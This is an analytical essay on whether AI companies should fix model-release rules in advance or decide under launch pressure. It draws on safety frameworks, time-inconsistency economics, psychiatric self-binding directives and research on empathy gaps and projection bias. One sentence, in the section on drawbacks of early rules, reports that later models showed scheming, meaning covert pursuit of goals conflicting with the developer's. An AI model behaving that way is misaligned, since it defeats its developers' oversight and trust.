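# Precommitting to AI release rules because pressure may impair judgment

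## The argument for deciding the rules in calm conditions

Precommitment means restricting one's own later choices by a rule, a penalty or the removal of an option. Some people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence want AI companies to precommit by writing down, long before a model exists, the conditions under which they will hold it back. The alternative is discretion, which means deciding when the time comes, with the information available then. A common argument for precommitment is that whoever decides at that point will face a deadline, rivals and commercial pressure, which may distort their judgment.

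Suppose a company plans to launch a newly trained model in nine days, and a competitor will probably launch in the same week. The company's safety tests are reassuring except in biology, where the model correctly answers most of the safety team's quick questions about dangerous pathogens. The team can no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon, but it doesn't know whether the model would help much. A study in which volunteers do laboratory work with the model's advice would provide better evidence, but it would take months. The chief executive can launch, launch with stricter filters on biological questions, or wait.

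The company is invented, but real companies face the same problems. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, but that this is not enough to show that the risk is high. It also reported that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Launches also cluster. In July, a single issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), covered new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta. Companies do sometimes delay releases. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers,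 the software that detects harmful requests.

### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It makes a release decision when it decides to make a model available to users, use it inside the company, or publish its weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. With each of these decisions, the company accepts some risk, whether or not anyone states how much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious person uses a model's instructions to acquire a biological weapon.

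Most frontier developers now publish a safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

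Frameworks usually rely on thresholds, which are test results or capability levels that trigger some action. In older industries, thresholds often limit risk directly. American aviation rules, which Koessler and colleagues cite, limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers have too little data on past incidents to estimate risk that precisely, so they measure what a model can do and use that as a proxy for the danger. Koessler and colleagues recommend this approach for now, with risk estimates helping to set the capability thresholds.

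An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, set out a full example in a Carnegie Endowment primer in September 2024. It concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still also want to. A model that advised anyone who asked would remove the expertise barrier.

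The "if" in Karnofsky's example is a model's ability to guide a malicious person, step by step, until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests reading "substantial" as more than 10 percent, and he pictures someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. In practice, this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. Part of the appeal is that developers whose models lack the capability are unaffected, so people who expect the danger soon and people who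 never expect it can agree to the same commitment.

Finding out whether a model has reached the threshold is harder. The ideal experiment would have novices try to build and release a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run it. Testers can instead use harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty or sets of questions. The laboratory tasks are slow and expensive, while the question sets are cheap but give a clear result only when the model does badly. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is a poor substitute for a biologist, but one that answers them well may still be unable to get an amateur through the practical work. The company with nine days left has a model that did well on the questions, so it still doesn't know whether the model has reached the threshold.

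Karnofsky's remedy is to leave a buffer by starting the safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near. His later paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), also proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice. For example, the model might lead an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passed, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability. Karnofsky described the thresholds as educated guesses that companies would refine over time.

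### The five premises

Karnofsky's 2024 primer made a case for these commitments that does not depend on anyone judging poorly under pressure. He expected them to help companies schedule work on safeguards and to give regulators a tested model to copy. Koessler and colleagues come closer to the argument from judgment. They write that companies "have strong incentives to argue that risk estimates are acceptable in hindsight", and a limit fixed in advance can prevent such motivated reasoning. Setting the criteria first is also ordinary advice in risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists criteria for deployment decisions among the things to settle before a risk assessment begins.

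Written out in full, the argument from judgment has five premises:

1. The people who take the release decision will take it under pressure.
2. Pressure makes their judgment worse.
3. The company can foresee this while it is still calm.
4. People who write a rule early will choose better than people who decide late, even though they know less.
5. The rule will hold when the company needs it.

Psychologists call a calm condition a cold state, and a condition of strong emotion, drive or arousal a hot state. The argument assumes that a company writes its rule in something like a cold state, and that without the rule it would decide about the release in something like a hot state.

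All five premises have to be true for the conclusion to follow, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

Whether release decisions happen under pressure depends on the company. Useful evidence would include how much time testers had, whether launch dates moved after a rival's announcement, and testimony from people who were present when the decisions were made. Published frameworks are little help. Under Meta's, for instance, a leadership team requests more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the model for release, but it could deliberate for a month or an evening. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praised Meta's process as a whole but asked for more detail on who makes the decisions and when.

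To show that pressure worsens judgment, researchers would ideally assign people at random to decide with or without it, on problems that have a known right answer. Pressure can change a decision without making it worse. For example, an executive who accepts more risk when delay becomes more expensive may be reasoning well. Investigations of real disasters, such as the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, have realistic stakes, but the cases are few and the investigators already know how each one ended. Results from volunteers in a laboratory also may not apply to a company with committees, a board and thousands of employees.

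Researchers can test how well people foresee their decisions under pressure by asking them for predictions while they are calm, then putting them under pressure and comparing. Poor predictions could undermine the argument for deciding the rules in calm conditions. Planners who underestimate the pressure may see no need for a rule, or may write one with too many exceptions. They also have to guess which way the pressure will push. A rival's launch pushes executives toward release, while a recent scandal might push the same executives toward more caution than the evidence warrants.

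Testing whether people choose better by writing rules in advance than by deciding at the time requires comparing what the rule would have required with what people actually decided in the same cases, along with some record of which turned out better. Fields that repeat a decision thousands of times can provide this evidence. Frontier AI cannot yet, because there have been few such decisions and, as Koessler and colleagues observe, there is little data from past incidents.

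It is unclear whether a rule will hold until a company has to sacrifice something to obey it. The company could then break the rule openly, but there are easier ways to avoid it. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collected complaints that developers define their thresholds too loosely. One example was the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's framework, which reasonable observers could interpret differently. Koessler and colleagues concede a related weakness in their own proposal, which is that a fixed limit on acceptable risk gives a company more reason to produce low risk estimates. The chief executive with nine days left may not need to override the rule, only to conclude that the biology result falls just short of the threshold.

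### Two different reasons to commit

The argument so far has been that pressure impairs judgment, leading decision-makers to misread the evidence or forget what they care about. Competition can add to this pressure, as people who favor precommitment often suggest, but it is also a separate reason to precommit. A race incentive is a real gain from moving before a rival, and it would tempt even a decision-maker with sound judgment.

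Even if the chief executive in the example sleeps well, reads the biology results carefully and estimates the danger correctly, the company might still lose customers, revenue and talented staff to the competitor by waiting. If the competitor is less careful, waiting might not make the public any safer. The company's losses can be large. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei on Anthropic's decision to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which is separate from the pause in releases. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

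One way to tell whether impaired judgment or a competitive incentive is behind a launch is to imagine the same decision without the deadline and excitement, but with the rival still present. The problem was judgment if the executive would now wait, but if they would still launch, it was the incentive, and more calm will not help. Karnofsky's own position is an example of the second case. In a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argued that responsible developers should not slow down alone when others will not. He had held versions of that view for years, so it is hard to attribute to the pressure of a launch.

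Impaired judgment and race incentives also call for different remedies. A company can do a good deal by itself to guard against impaired judgment, such as setting a written threshold, requiring a waiting period or appointing a reviewer who has no stake in the launch. But a race incentive also affects the people who write the rule. Even in calm conditions, they know that a rival may not stop, and they can write an escape clause for that reason. Karnofsky recommended in his 2024 primer that early voluntary commitments contain one. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it cited the danger of falling behind less responsible developers, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. To change the incentive, someone has to bind the rivals as well, or make breaking the rule worse for a company than obeying it. Karnofsky conceded in the primer that a voluntary promise will probably not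 restrain a company for long when it could make a great deal of money, and that regulation would have to follow.

In motivated reasoning, an incentive impairs judgment. An executive who wants to launch for sound commercial reasons may come to sincerely believe that an ambiguous test result was harmless. A threshold fixed in advance may stop the executive from shifting the standard of acceptable risk, but it doesn't change the wish to launch.

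### What an early rule gives up

The main drawback of deciding early is that the rules are written without later information. This drawback is unusually serious in AI because the technology changes so fast. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs; by early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, when GPT-4 was its latest public model. Pistillo points out that later models showed dangerous capabilities that the framework did not cover, including scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the developer's.

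A misdirected rule can also take effort away from more useful work. In the 2026 essay, Karnofsky conceded that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but argued that binding ones can commit a company to measures that do little for safety. He worried that Anthropic's emphasis on protecting model weights had led it to neglect duller security work across the company. He had come to think that binding commitments are harder to get right than he once supposed.

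An if-then commitment loses less than an unconditional ban would, because it depends on test results that nobody has yet. However, it cannot take into account kinds of information that its writers did not think to ask for. In the weapons example, governments might restrict access to synthetic DNA so tightly that even expert advice would no longer get an amateur to a working weapon. The threshold would then hold back a model that had become much less dangerous. A model can also stay below every threshold in the framework and still be dangerous in some way that the framework omits.

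All twelve company policies in METR's comparison let the company change its rules. A company can use this to correct a bad threshold, but it can also loosen a good one shortly before a launch.

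## Self-binding and when a rule made earlier beats a decision made later

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Before the ship comes within earshot, he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. People now call an arrangement a "Ulysses contract" when someone of sound mind instructs others to ignore that person's later requests. A company that can loosen its release rule shortly before a launch has not bound itself in this way.

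### Changing one's mind without learning anything

Those lines from the *Odyssey* open the paper that brought the problem into economics, Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz imagined a person who makes the best possible plan today for spending money over the coming years. He argued that people generally will not keep to such a plan, even if everything turns out as expected, because they give extra weight to the near term.

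Suppose someone counts anything that happens today at full value and anything later at half. On Monday they consider a chore that takes 6 units of effort on Tuesday and brings a benefit of 10 on Wednesday. Both lie in the future, so they count as 3 and 5, and the person decides to do the chore. On Tuesday the effort counts as 6 and the benefit still as 5, so they put it off. This is time inconsistency, which means planning one thing for a future date and preferring another when the date comes, without having learned anything new. Strotz showed that people avoid it only if they discount the future at a constant rate, so that the importance of one year relative to the next is the same whenever they consider it.

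Someone who foresees the problem can respond in two ways. One is to precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty. Strotz had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. The other, which he called consistent planning, is to reject any plan that one will not follow and choose the best of the rest. A company that took this approach would promise only the safeguards it expected to be willing to apply at release.

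Strotz thought it odd that people do not precommit more often. His explanation was that people don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, and will give something up to keep their options open. He also doubted that anyone could say which of a person's successive selves should decide. In practice, he would trust people to bind themselves for a period starting a couple of years later, but not for one starting at once. By that standard, a safety framework written two years before a launch deserves more trust than an amendment made two weeks before the launch.

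### Who ties the ropes

People often make commitments in everyday life. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, list people who cut up their credit cards, keep no alcohol in the house or rent a motel room for the day to get some writing done. Many of their examples appear in a 1984 work by the economist Thomas Schelling, who also studied commitments meant to influence an opponent. Bryan and colleagues exclude that second kind from their definition, giving the example of the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, whose owners wanted to deter an attack, not destroy the world. A developer's published threshold could restrain the company's own executives or show rivals and regulators what the company will do. Of these two uses, only restraining executives depends on anyone's judgment being impaired.

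The social theorist Jon Elster traced self-binding through many kinds of human and animal behavior in "Ulysses and the Sirens", the title essay of a 1979 book. Other writers applied the idea to constitutions, which on this view protect a people against its own predictable mistakes. Spinoza had made the comparison centuries earlier. Elster quotes him on the ancient Persians, who worshipped their kings as gods but gave them no power to repeal established laws.

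Elster later doubted that constitutions are essentially self-binding. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credited the change to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than the self-binding view. He pointed out that Ulysses, besides having himself tied up, put wax in his rowers' ears.

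Seip's remark fits safety frameworks well. A chief executive who signs one may be binding their later self, but a board or safety team that insists on one is binding the chief executive, and a company that asks legislators to copy its framework is binding its competitors. In the last two cases, those who want the rule may have different aims from those who must obey it, and so would want it even if everyone's judgment were perfect.

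Constitutions also lack an obvious equivalent of the ropes that held Ulysses. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, treats it as a puzzle why a popular president would obey a constitutional limit that blocks the president's immediate interests. Ulysses relied on a crew who could not hear him to keep him tied. A company that writes, interprets and amends its own framework has nobody in that role unless the company or a law appoints someone.

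### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

During a manic or psychotic episode, some psychiatric patients refuse treatment they would have wanted when well. A self-binding directive lets them consent in advance to compulsory care and instruct clinicians to overrule the refusal. Unlike an ordinary advance directive, a self-binding directive cannot be revoked by the patient in the circumstances for which it was written, according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study.

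The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008 and replaced it in 2020. The text published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's outlet for official documents, allows anyone aged sixteen or over to make one if they can reasonably judge their own interests in the matter. The patient writes it with the clinician responsible for their care. It must state:

- the circumstances in which compulsory care should begin, and those in which it should end
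- the kinds of care that the patient accepts, and for how long at most
- how long the directive remains valid
- which relatives or friends the clinicians should contact

An independent doctor or other approved expert certifies that the patient has the capacity to decide, and the patient, the clinician and the hospital's medical director all sign the directive. The patient can change or withdraw it only by repeating this procedure, including the certificate of capacity. Someone in the middle of a manic episode would presumably not get that certificate.

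The directive does not take effect by itself. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) describes the regular procedure, in which a public prosecutor petitions a judge, who must find a mental disorder, a resulting risk of harm, and no less intrusive way of preventing it. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven Dutch patients who had directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Some interviewees said that a patient can deteriorate within days, while authorization takes much longer. One nurse practitioner recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that care had to start immediately, but the authorization did not arrive within the expected three days. In another case, the hospital did not learn that a patient had a directive until a week after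 admitting her.

Even a court that acted quickly would have to decide whether the circumstances described in the directive had arrived. One patient's directive permitted "a bit of excitement", and the patient admitted that it was hard to tell when this became the start of mania. Few Dutch patients have completed a directive, and clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. Writing under the earlier law, Berghmans and van der Zanden (2012) warned in *Choosing to limit choice* that too many detailed rules would work against the patients they were meant to empower.

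Patients nonetheless seem to like the idea. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analyzed a survey sent to the mailing list of a British charity. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against it. The researchers also studied 565 written explanations, and 89% of the supporters who gave one said that illness distorts their thinking.

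Only about 6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and its question began by mentioning that some people think such a statement is a good idea. The survey also measured what people want, not whether directives leave them better off. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) reported that a European research team reviewed the arguments, interviewed patients, relatives and professionals, and judged that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, but this is also mostly evidence of opinion.

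Of the 65 respondents who explained why they rejected self-binding, 26 said that their thinking when unwell is valid. One enjoyed being manic, got a lot done in that state, and considered only the depressive episodes destructive. Another wrote, "I'm still a human and have the right to make decisions". Surveying people while they are well doesn't settle whether their earlier decisions should override the ones they make later when unwell, because only the earlier self is answering.

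Bryan and colleagues make the same objection with the example of Rachel, a runner who signs a contract before a ten-mile run to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. The penalty may be too small to stop her from walking, in which case she loses the money. The contract could also keep her running and leave her worse off, because halfway round she knows more about how much the run hurts than she did at the start, and she may be right to want to walk. Her choices alone don't show whether her mistake was signing the contract or wanting to walk. To tell, we would need to know whether she was better informed before the run or during it, and whether the pain gave her useful information or distorted her judgment.

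Psychiatric patients often have good evidence on that point. About 62% of those who explained their answers had been in hospital for their illness at least once, so many could compare what they wanted during an episode with what they thought of it afterwards. AI executives have fewer past launches to learn from, and the people involved in a launch rarely all agree afterwards that their judgment was impaired. There is also no independent doctor to certify that a chief executive was thinking clearly when the framework was signed, or was no longer doing so by launch week.

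### How much freedom to leave

If the later self is both better informed and more tempted, neither complete freedom nor a fixed instruction is likely to be best. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out what lies between them. In their model, a person has a fixed sum to divide between spending now, *c*, and saving, *s*. The planner, who sets the rules in advance, doesn't know how urgent the need for money will be. The later self learns this need, θ, but gives the future too little weight. The planner wants to maximize

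θU(*c*) + W(*s*),

where U and W measure the satisfaction from spending and from savings. The later self maximizes

θU(*c*) + βW(*s*),

with β less than 1. They agree about how urgent the need is and disagree only about how much the future matters. If an outsider could verify the need, the planner could write a rule that depended on it, and there would be no conflict between commitment and flexibility. Since only the later self knows it, the planner can do no more than remove some of the choices.

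Dividing the later self's formula by β shows which ones. The result, (θ/β)U(*c*) + W(*s*), is what the planner would maximize if the need were θ/β, so the later self behaves like a planner who exaggerates the need. Suppose β is 0.8 and needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. A later self with a need of 0.8 spends too much, as if the need were 1, but the planner can't distinguish this from someone whose need really is 1. A later self with a need of 1.3 wants to spend as if it were about 1.6. No possible need would justify that much spending, so the planner loses nothing by forbidding it.

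The best rule therefore includes a minimum level of savings. In this example, the minimum restrains everyone whose need is above 1. Their average need is 1.25, so the rule lets them spend as much as the planner would want for a need of 1.25. People with smaller needs choose freely and overspend somewhat, but the planner accepts this because it lets them respond to what they know. As temptation grows, the minimum rises and restrains more people. If β falls to 0.5, it restrains everyone and leaves no discretion.

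Amador and colleagues proved that a floor with complete freedom above it is the best rule if and only if the distribution of needs meets a condition, which is roughly that large needs don't become rare too abruptly. Many common distributions meet it, and nearly all do when temptation is weak.

Some rules require "money burning", meaning that the person throws away some of the money. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* also wrongly concluded that the best rule never requires this when only two levels of need are possible, and never requires it at the highest levels of need. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showed that money burning can be optimal in both cases, and supplied corrected results. A planner may do better to allow high spending on condition that some money is wasted than to prohibit it, because someone with a weaker need will not accept the loss. The equivalent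 for a release rule would be a burdensome procedure for exceptions, which a team would go through only if it had an unusually good reason to launch.

The planner and the later self can also be different people. Amador and colleagues apply the model to citizens who limit what their government can spend. The government knows more about the value of public services but always wants to spend more than the citizens would. If a board is the planner and a launch team is the later self, the corresponding rule is a minimum safety standard. The team may not release an AI model that falls below it but may be more cautious. This works only if pressure pushes the team toward release, since a minimum standard doesn't prevent excessive caution. The economic model also assumes that the later self obeys the limit.

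### A rule that relies on an imperfect test

How well an if-then commitment works depends on the test that triggers it. In a simple example, a team knows the truth but has to decide under pressure, while a rule is unaffected by pressure but relies on a faulty test result.

Let *v* be the true value of releasing a model, counting both benefits and harms, and suppose *v* is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. The right decision is to release the model when *v* is positive. Under discretion, the team knows *v*, but pressure adds a bias *b*, so the team releases the model whenever *v* + *b* is positive. Under the rule, the team releases the model whenever a test reading of *v* + *e* is positive, where the error *e* is equally likely to be anywhere from −*k* to *k*. Neither *b* nor *k* exceeds 10.

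The team makes a mistake only when *v* is between −*b* and 0. This happens with probability *b*/20, and the average loss is then *b*/2, so the expected loss under discretion is *b*²/40. The rule gives the wrong decision when the error in the reading is large enough to change its sign. For a model whose true value is between 0 and *k*, the probability of this is (*k* − *v*)/2*k*, and the loss is *v*. Adding up these cases and the matching ones below zero gives an expected loss of *k*²/120.

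Both formulas equal the average squared error divided by 40, so the rule does better when *b* is greater than *k*/√3, or about 0.58*k*. Pressure does more damage than a test error of the same maximum size because it is always present and always pushes the same way, whereas many test errors are small.

The table also includes a third arrangement, in which the test sets only a minimum. The team cannot release a model that fails, but it can still hold back one that passes.

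| Pressure and maximum test error | Discretion | Rule | Test as a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 3, *k* = 4 | 0.225 | 0.133 | 0.123 |
| *b* = 2, *k* = 4 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.100 |

With the same test, a modest change in pressure reverses the ranking of the rule and discretion. Using the test as a minimum requirement beats both when *b* is 3 and ties with discretion when *b* is 2, because the team can use its own knowledge to stop some bad releases that pass the test.

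The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *b* for an AI company. The example makes discretion look better than it is, because a real team doesn't know the true value of a release. It also makes the rule look better than it is, because it assumes that test errors average out to zero and that pressure cannot influence the reading. It further assumes that everyone obeys the rule and that nobody can wait for a better test.

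Most importantly, the example omits that the two kinds of mistake may not be equally harmful. It caps the harm from a bad release at 10, which is also the most that a delay can forfeit, but a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could do far more damage than that. Suppose that each unit of loss from a wrongful release counts ten times as much as a unit from a wrongful delay. Every mistake under discretion is a wrongful release, compared with only half of the rule's mistakes. When *b* is 2, the expected loss therefore becomes 1.0 under discretion and about 0.73 under the rule. At this value of *b*, the rule does better whenever a unit of loss from a wrongful release counts more than twice as much as a unit from a wrongful delay.

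Discretion can also be better when the two mistakes do unequal harm. A delay might be the more harmful mistake if the model would have helped defenders find security flaws before attackers did. In the case where *b* is 3, discretion is better once a wrongful delay does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a wrongful release.

People who write a rule in advance can also adjust the threshold to reflect these losses. If wrongful releases count ten times as much and *k* is 4, the best threshold is a reading of about 2.1 instead of 0. This reduces the rule's expected loss from 0.73 to about 0.31, but it also holds back more models that were safe to release.

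## Why calm planners underestimate future pressure

Those examples assumed that everyone obeys the rule. A real rule needs something to stop people from breaking it, such as a penalty, and whoever writes the rule has to judge in advance how strong the temptation will be. Experiments suggest that calm people tend to underestimate it. So even if being calm helps a planner decide what the company should do, it may also lead them to underestimate what it would take to make the company do it.

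### The empathy gap

The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, an opium addict, used to hire porters to keep him out of opium dens. When the craving came back, he hired more porters to scare off the first ones. *Thinking about Feeling* (Nordgren, 2007) uses the story to introduce the empathy gap, which means misjudging how one would think or act in a different emotional state. The term comes from a 1996 paper by the economist George Loewenstein.

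Calm people underestimate how strongly hunger, fear or craving will affect them, which psychologists call a cold-to-hot empathy gap. Nordgren cites a survey of high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day. Only 15% expected to be smoking five years later, but 43% were. The reverse is a hot-to-cold empathy gap, in which people who are hungry, frightened or excited overestimate how long their present preferences will last. A hungry shopper buys more food than they will want after dinner.

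Hot-to-cold gaps could affect release decisions too. Executives in launch week may believe their reasons for launching will look just as good in a month, and so see no point in waiting. People who write a safety rule right after a scandal may also be in a hot state and make the rule stricter than they will later want. In *Changing Places*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) note that researchers have studied hot-to-cold gaps less than cold-to-hot gaps. They suspect this is because cold-to-hot gaps are more relevant to addiction and other problems that arise in the heat of the moment.

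Loewenstein's explanation was that people remember emotional states poorly. They can recall that they were extremely hungry, and why, but they cannot bring back the feeling. Van Boven and colleagues add that emotion changes what people pay attention to, how close events seem, how they interpret ambiguous information and what they feel inclined to do. People barely notice these effects as they happen, so they have little basis for predicting them.

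### Projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, a working paper that they published in revised form in 2003, expressed the mistake as a formula. Projection bias means exaggerating how far one's future preferences will resemble one's present ones. In its simplest form,

predicted utility = (1 − α)·u(*c*, future state) + α·u(*c*, present state).

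Here *u* measures how much someone in a given state values *c*, which can be a purchase or an action. The number α lies between 0 and 1. Someone with an α of 0 predicts correctly, and someone with an α of 1 expects to feel exactly as they do now.

Suppose a calm planner values the benefit to a developer of releasing a model early at 2 and counts the risk to the public as 4, so early release is a bad idea. In launch week, the same benefit will seem worth 10. The planner expects nobody to give the risk any weight by then, and so wants a penalty large enough to outweigh the benefit by itself. With an α of 0.4, the planner predicts that the benefit will seem worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and sets a penalty of 8 to be safe. In launch week, the executives value early release at 10, so they release the model and accept the penalty. The company would have been better off with no rule, because it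 would still have released the model early but would not have paid the penalty.

The formula also applies when the executives try, during launch week, to predict how they will value the release once they are calm. They predict 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2. They expect no regrets because 5.2 is more than the 4 they assigned to the risk, but once they are calm they will value the release at only 2.

The planner's prediction was too low by 3.2, which is α times the difference between the two states, so the error grows as the pressure intensifies. The planner added a margin of 1.2, but this would have been enough only if α were 0.15 or less. Someone who knew their own α could correct for it, but α may vary from one kind of state to another. Loewenstein and colleagues warn that using one α for all states is too restrictive, because most people who have never been addicted can probably imagine thirst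 better than a craving for cocaine.

In this model, people know which state is coming and which way it will change their preferences, but they underestimate how much. A planner could therefore foresee the deadline, the rival's launch and the tired staff in detail and still set the penalty too low.

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as buying a car after a dealer has got the customer excited. A release rule could likewise include a waiting period to let excitement fade. Its writers would have to judge how long the excitement will last, but not how strong it will be.

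### What people predicted and what they did

Most of the evidence on these errors concerns hunger, craving, embarrassment and exercise. None of the experiments put executives through a product launch.

Van Boven and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers offered some people $5 to dance to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of a large audience and asked others in the same room to imagine the offer. Of those who imagined it, 31% thought they would dance, but only 8% of those with a real choice agreed to. The people imagining it would have danced for about $21, while those facing it wanted about $53. This experiment compared different people, but Nordgren describes a similar one that tracked the same students. Far fewer were willing to mime in front of their classmates than had predicted a week earlier that they would be.

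In these experiments, the hot state made people more reluctant to act, whereas launch pressure would usually make them more eager. The results show that people underestimate how much a feeling will affect their choices, but they don't show that the feeling will lead them to take more risks.

Other experiments make it possible to estimate α. People who own something usually want more money for it than others would pay, partly because losing it is unpleasant. In two studies that Van Boven and colleagues combine, researchers gave coffee mugs to randomly chosen participants. On average, owners wanted at least $5.78 and buyers would pay at most $1.69. Buyers guessed that owners would want $4.18, and owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.30. Both guesses give an α of about 0.39 in the formula, almost the same as the planner's in the example.

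Those were guesses about other people. In a later study with 76 students, Van Boven and colleagues also had participants predict their own price in the other role. Buyers of a chocolate bar would pay $1.06 and thought they would sell it for $1.13 if they owned it. Actual owners wanted $2.52. This implies an α of about 0.95, so the buyers foresaw almost none of the change. For owners imagining themselves as buyers, α was about 0.44. The groups were small because half of the students traded highlighters instead, but an error that varies this much would be hard to correct with a standard safety margin.

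People seem to make this error even about states they have experienced, such as hunger. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either right after lunch or in the late afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry. The workers made their choice at one of the same two times of day. The table shows the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

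| State when choosing | Expected to be hungry | Expected to have just eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 56% |
| Just eaten | 42% | 26% |

The workers took their future hunger into account, since both groups chose unhealthy snacks more often for the late afternoon. But their present hunger also influenced their choices, even though it would be irrelevant in a week and everyone in the study had been hungry thousands of times before. Nordgren cites similar evidence that most women who had planned to give birth without anesthesia changed their minds during labor, and that those who had given birth before were just as likely to do so. An executive who has been through several launches may therefore still misjudge the pressure of the next one.

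In one of the original studies, visitors to a campus gym imagined being lost on a hike without food or water. Of those asked before exercising, 61% thought that thirst would bother them more than hunger, compared with 92% of those who had just exercised. O'Brien and Ellsworth later tested the same idea with a different procedure, which Van Boven and colleagues call a conceptual replication. People who answered outdoors in a Michigan winter were more likely than people indoors to think that cold would bother a lost hiker, but this effect disappeared when the hiker's politics differed from the participant's. Since nobody was lost in either study, neither can show which group predicted better.

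Market data provide good evidence that projection bias influences even expensive decisions. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* covers more than 40 million vehicle sales and 4 million house sales. The weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people bought a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car, although they would presumably own it in all seasons. A swimming pool or central air conditioning added more to a house's value when the house went under contract in summer than in winter. These results don't show how large the bias becomes under intense pressure, because the weather affects most people only mildly.

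### Restraint bias

Restraint bias is the tendency to overestimate one's ability to resist an impulse. People who have it see less need for precautions. *The Restraint Bias* (Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt, 2009) contains four studies of this bias.

The researchers first tested mental fatigue. Students did a memory task for either two minutes or twenty, then rated how well they could overcome fatigue. The tired students were less confident. They also planned to leave less of their studying until the end of term, about 53% compared with about 60% for the others, according to Live Science's *Temptation Harder to Resist Than You Think, Study Suggests*, which reports a sample of 74. The study measured only what students planned to do, so it can't show which group was right about its own self-control.

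For the next study, the researchers approached 79 people entering or leaving a cafeteria. Each chose a snack and could keep it and earn four euros by bringing it back uneaten a week later. People who had just eaten tended to take their first or second favorite, while hungry people guarded against temptation by taking their second or third. In the earlier version in Nordgren's thesis, 60% of the hungry group returned the snack, compared with 39% of those who had just eaten. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the groups.

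In another study, 53 student smokers took a fake test that rated their impulse control as high or low. They then tried to watch the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* without smoking, and could earn more by keeping a cigarette closer. Students with a high rating typically held it in their hand, while the others left it on the desk. About 33% of the first group smoked during the film, compared with 11% of the second. Of the four studies, this one gives the best evidence that overconfidence itself leads people to give in, because the researchers changed the students' confidence and then saw how they behaved. But if the groups were of equal size, about nine students smoked in the first group and three in the second.

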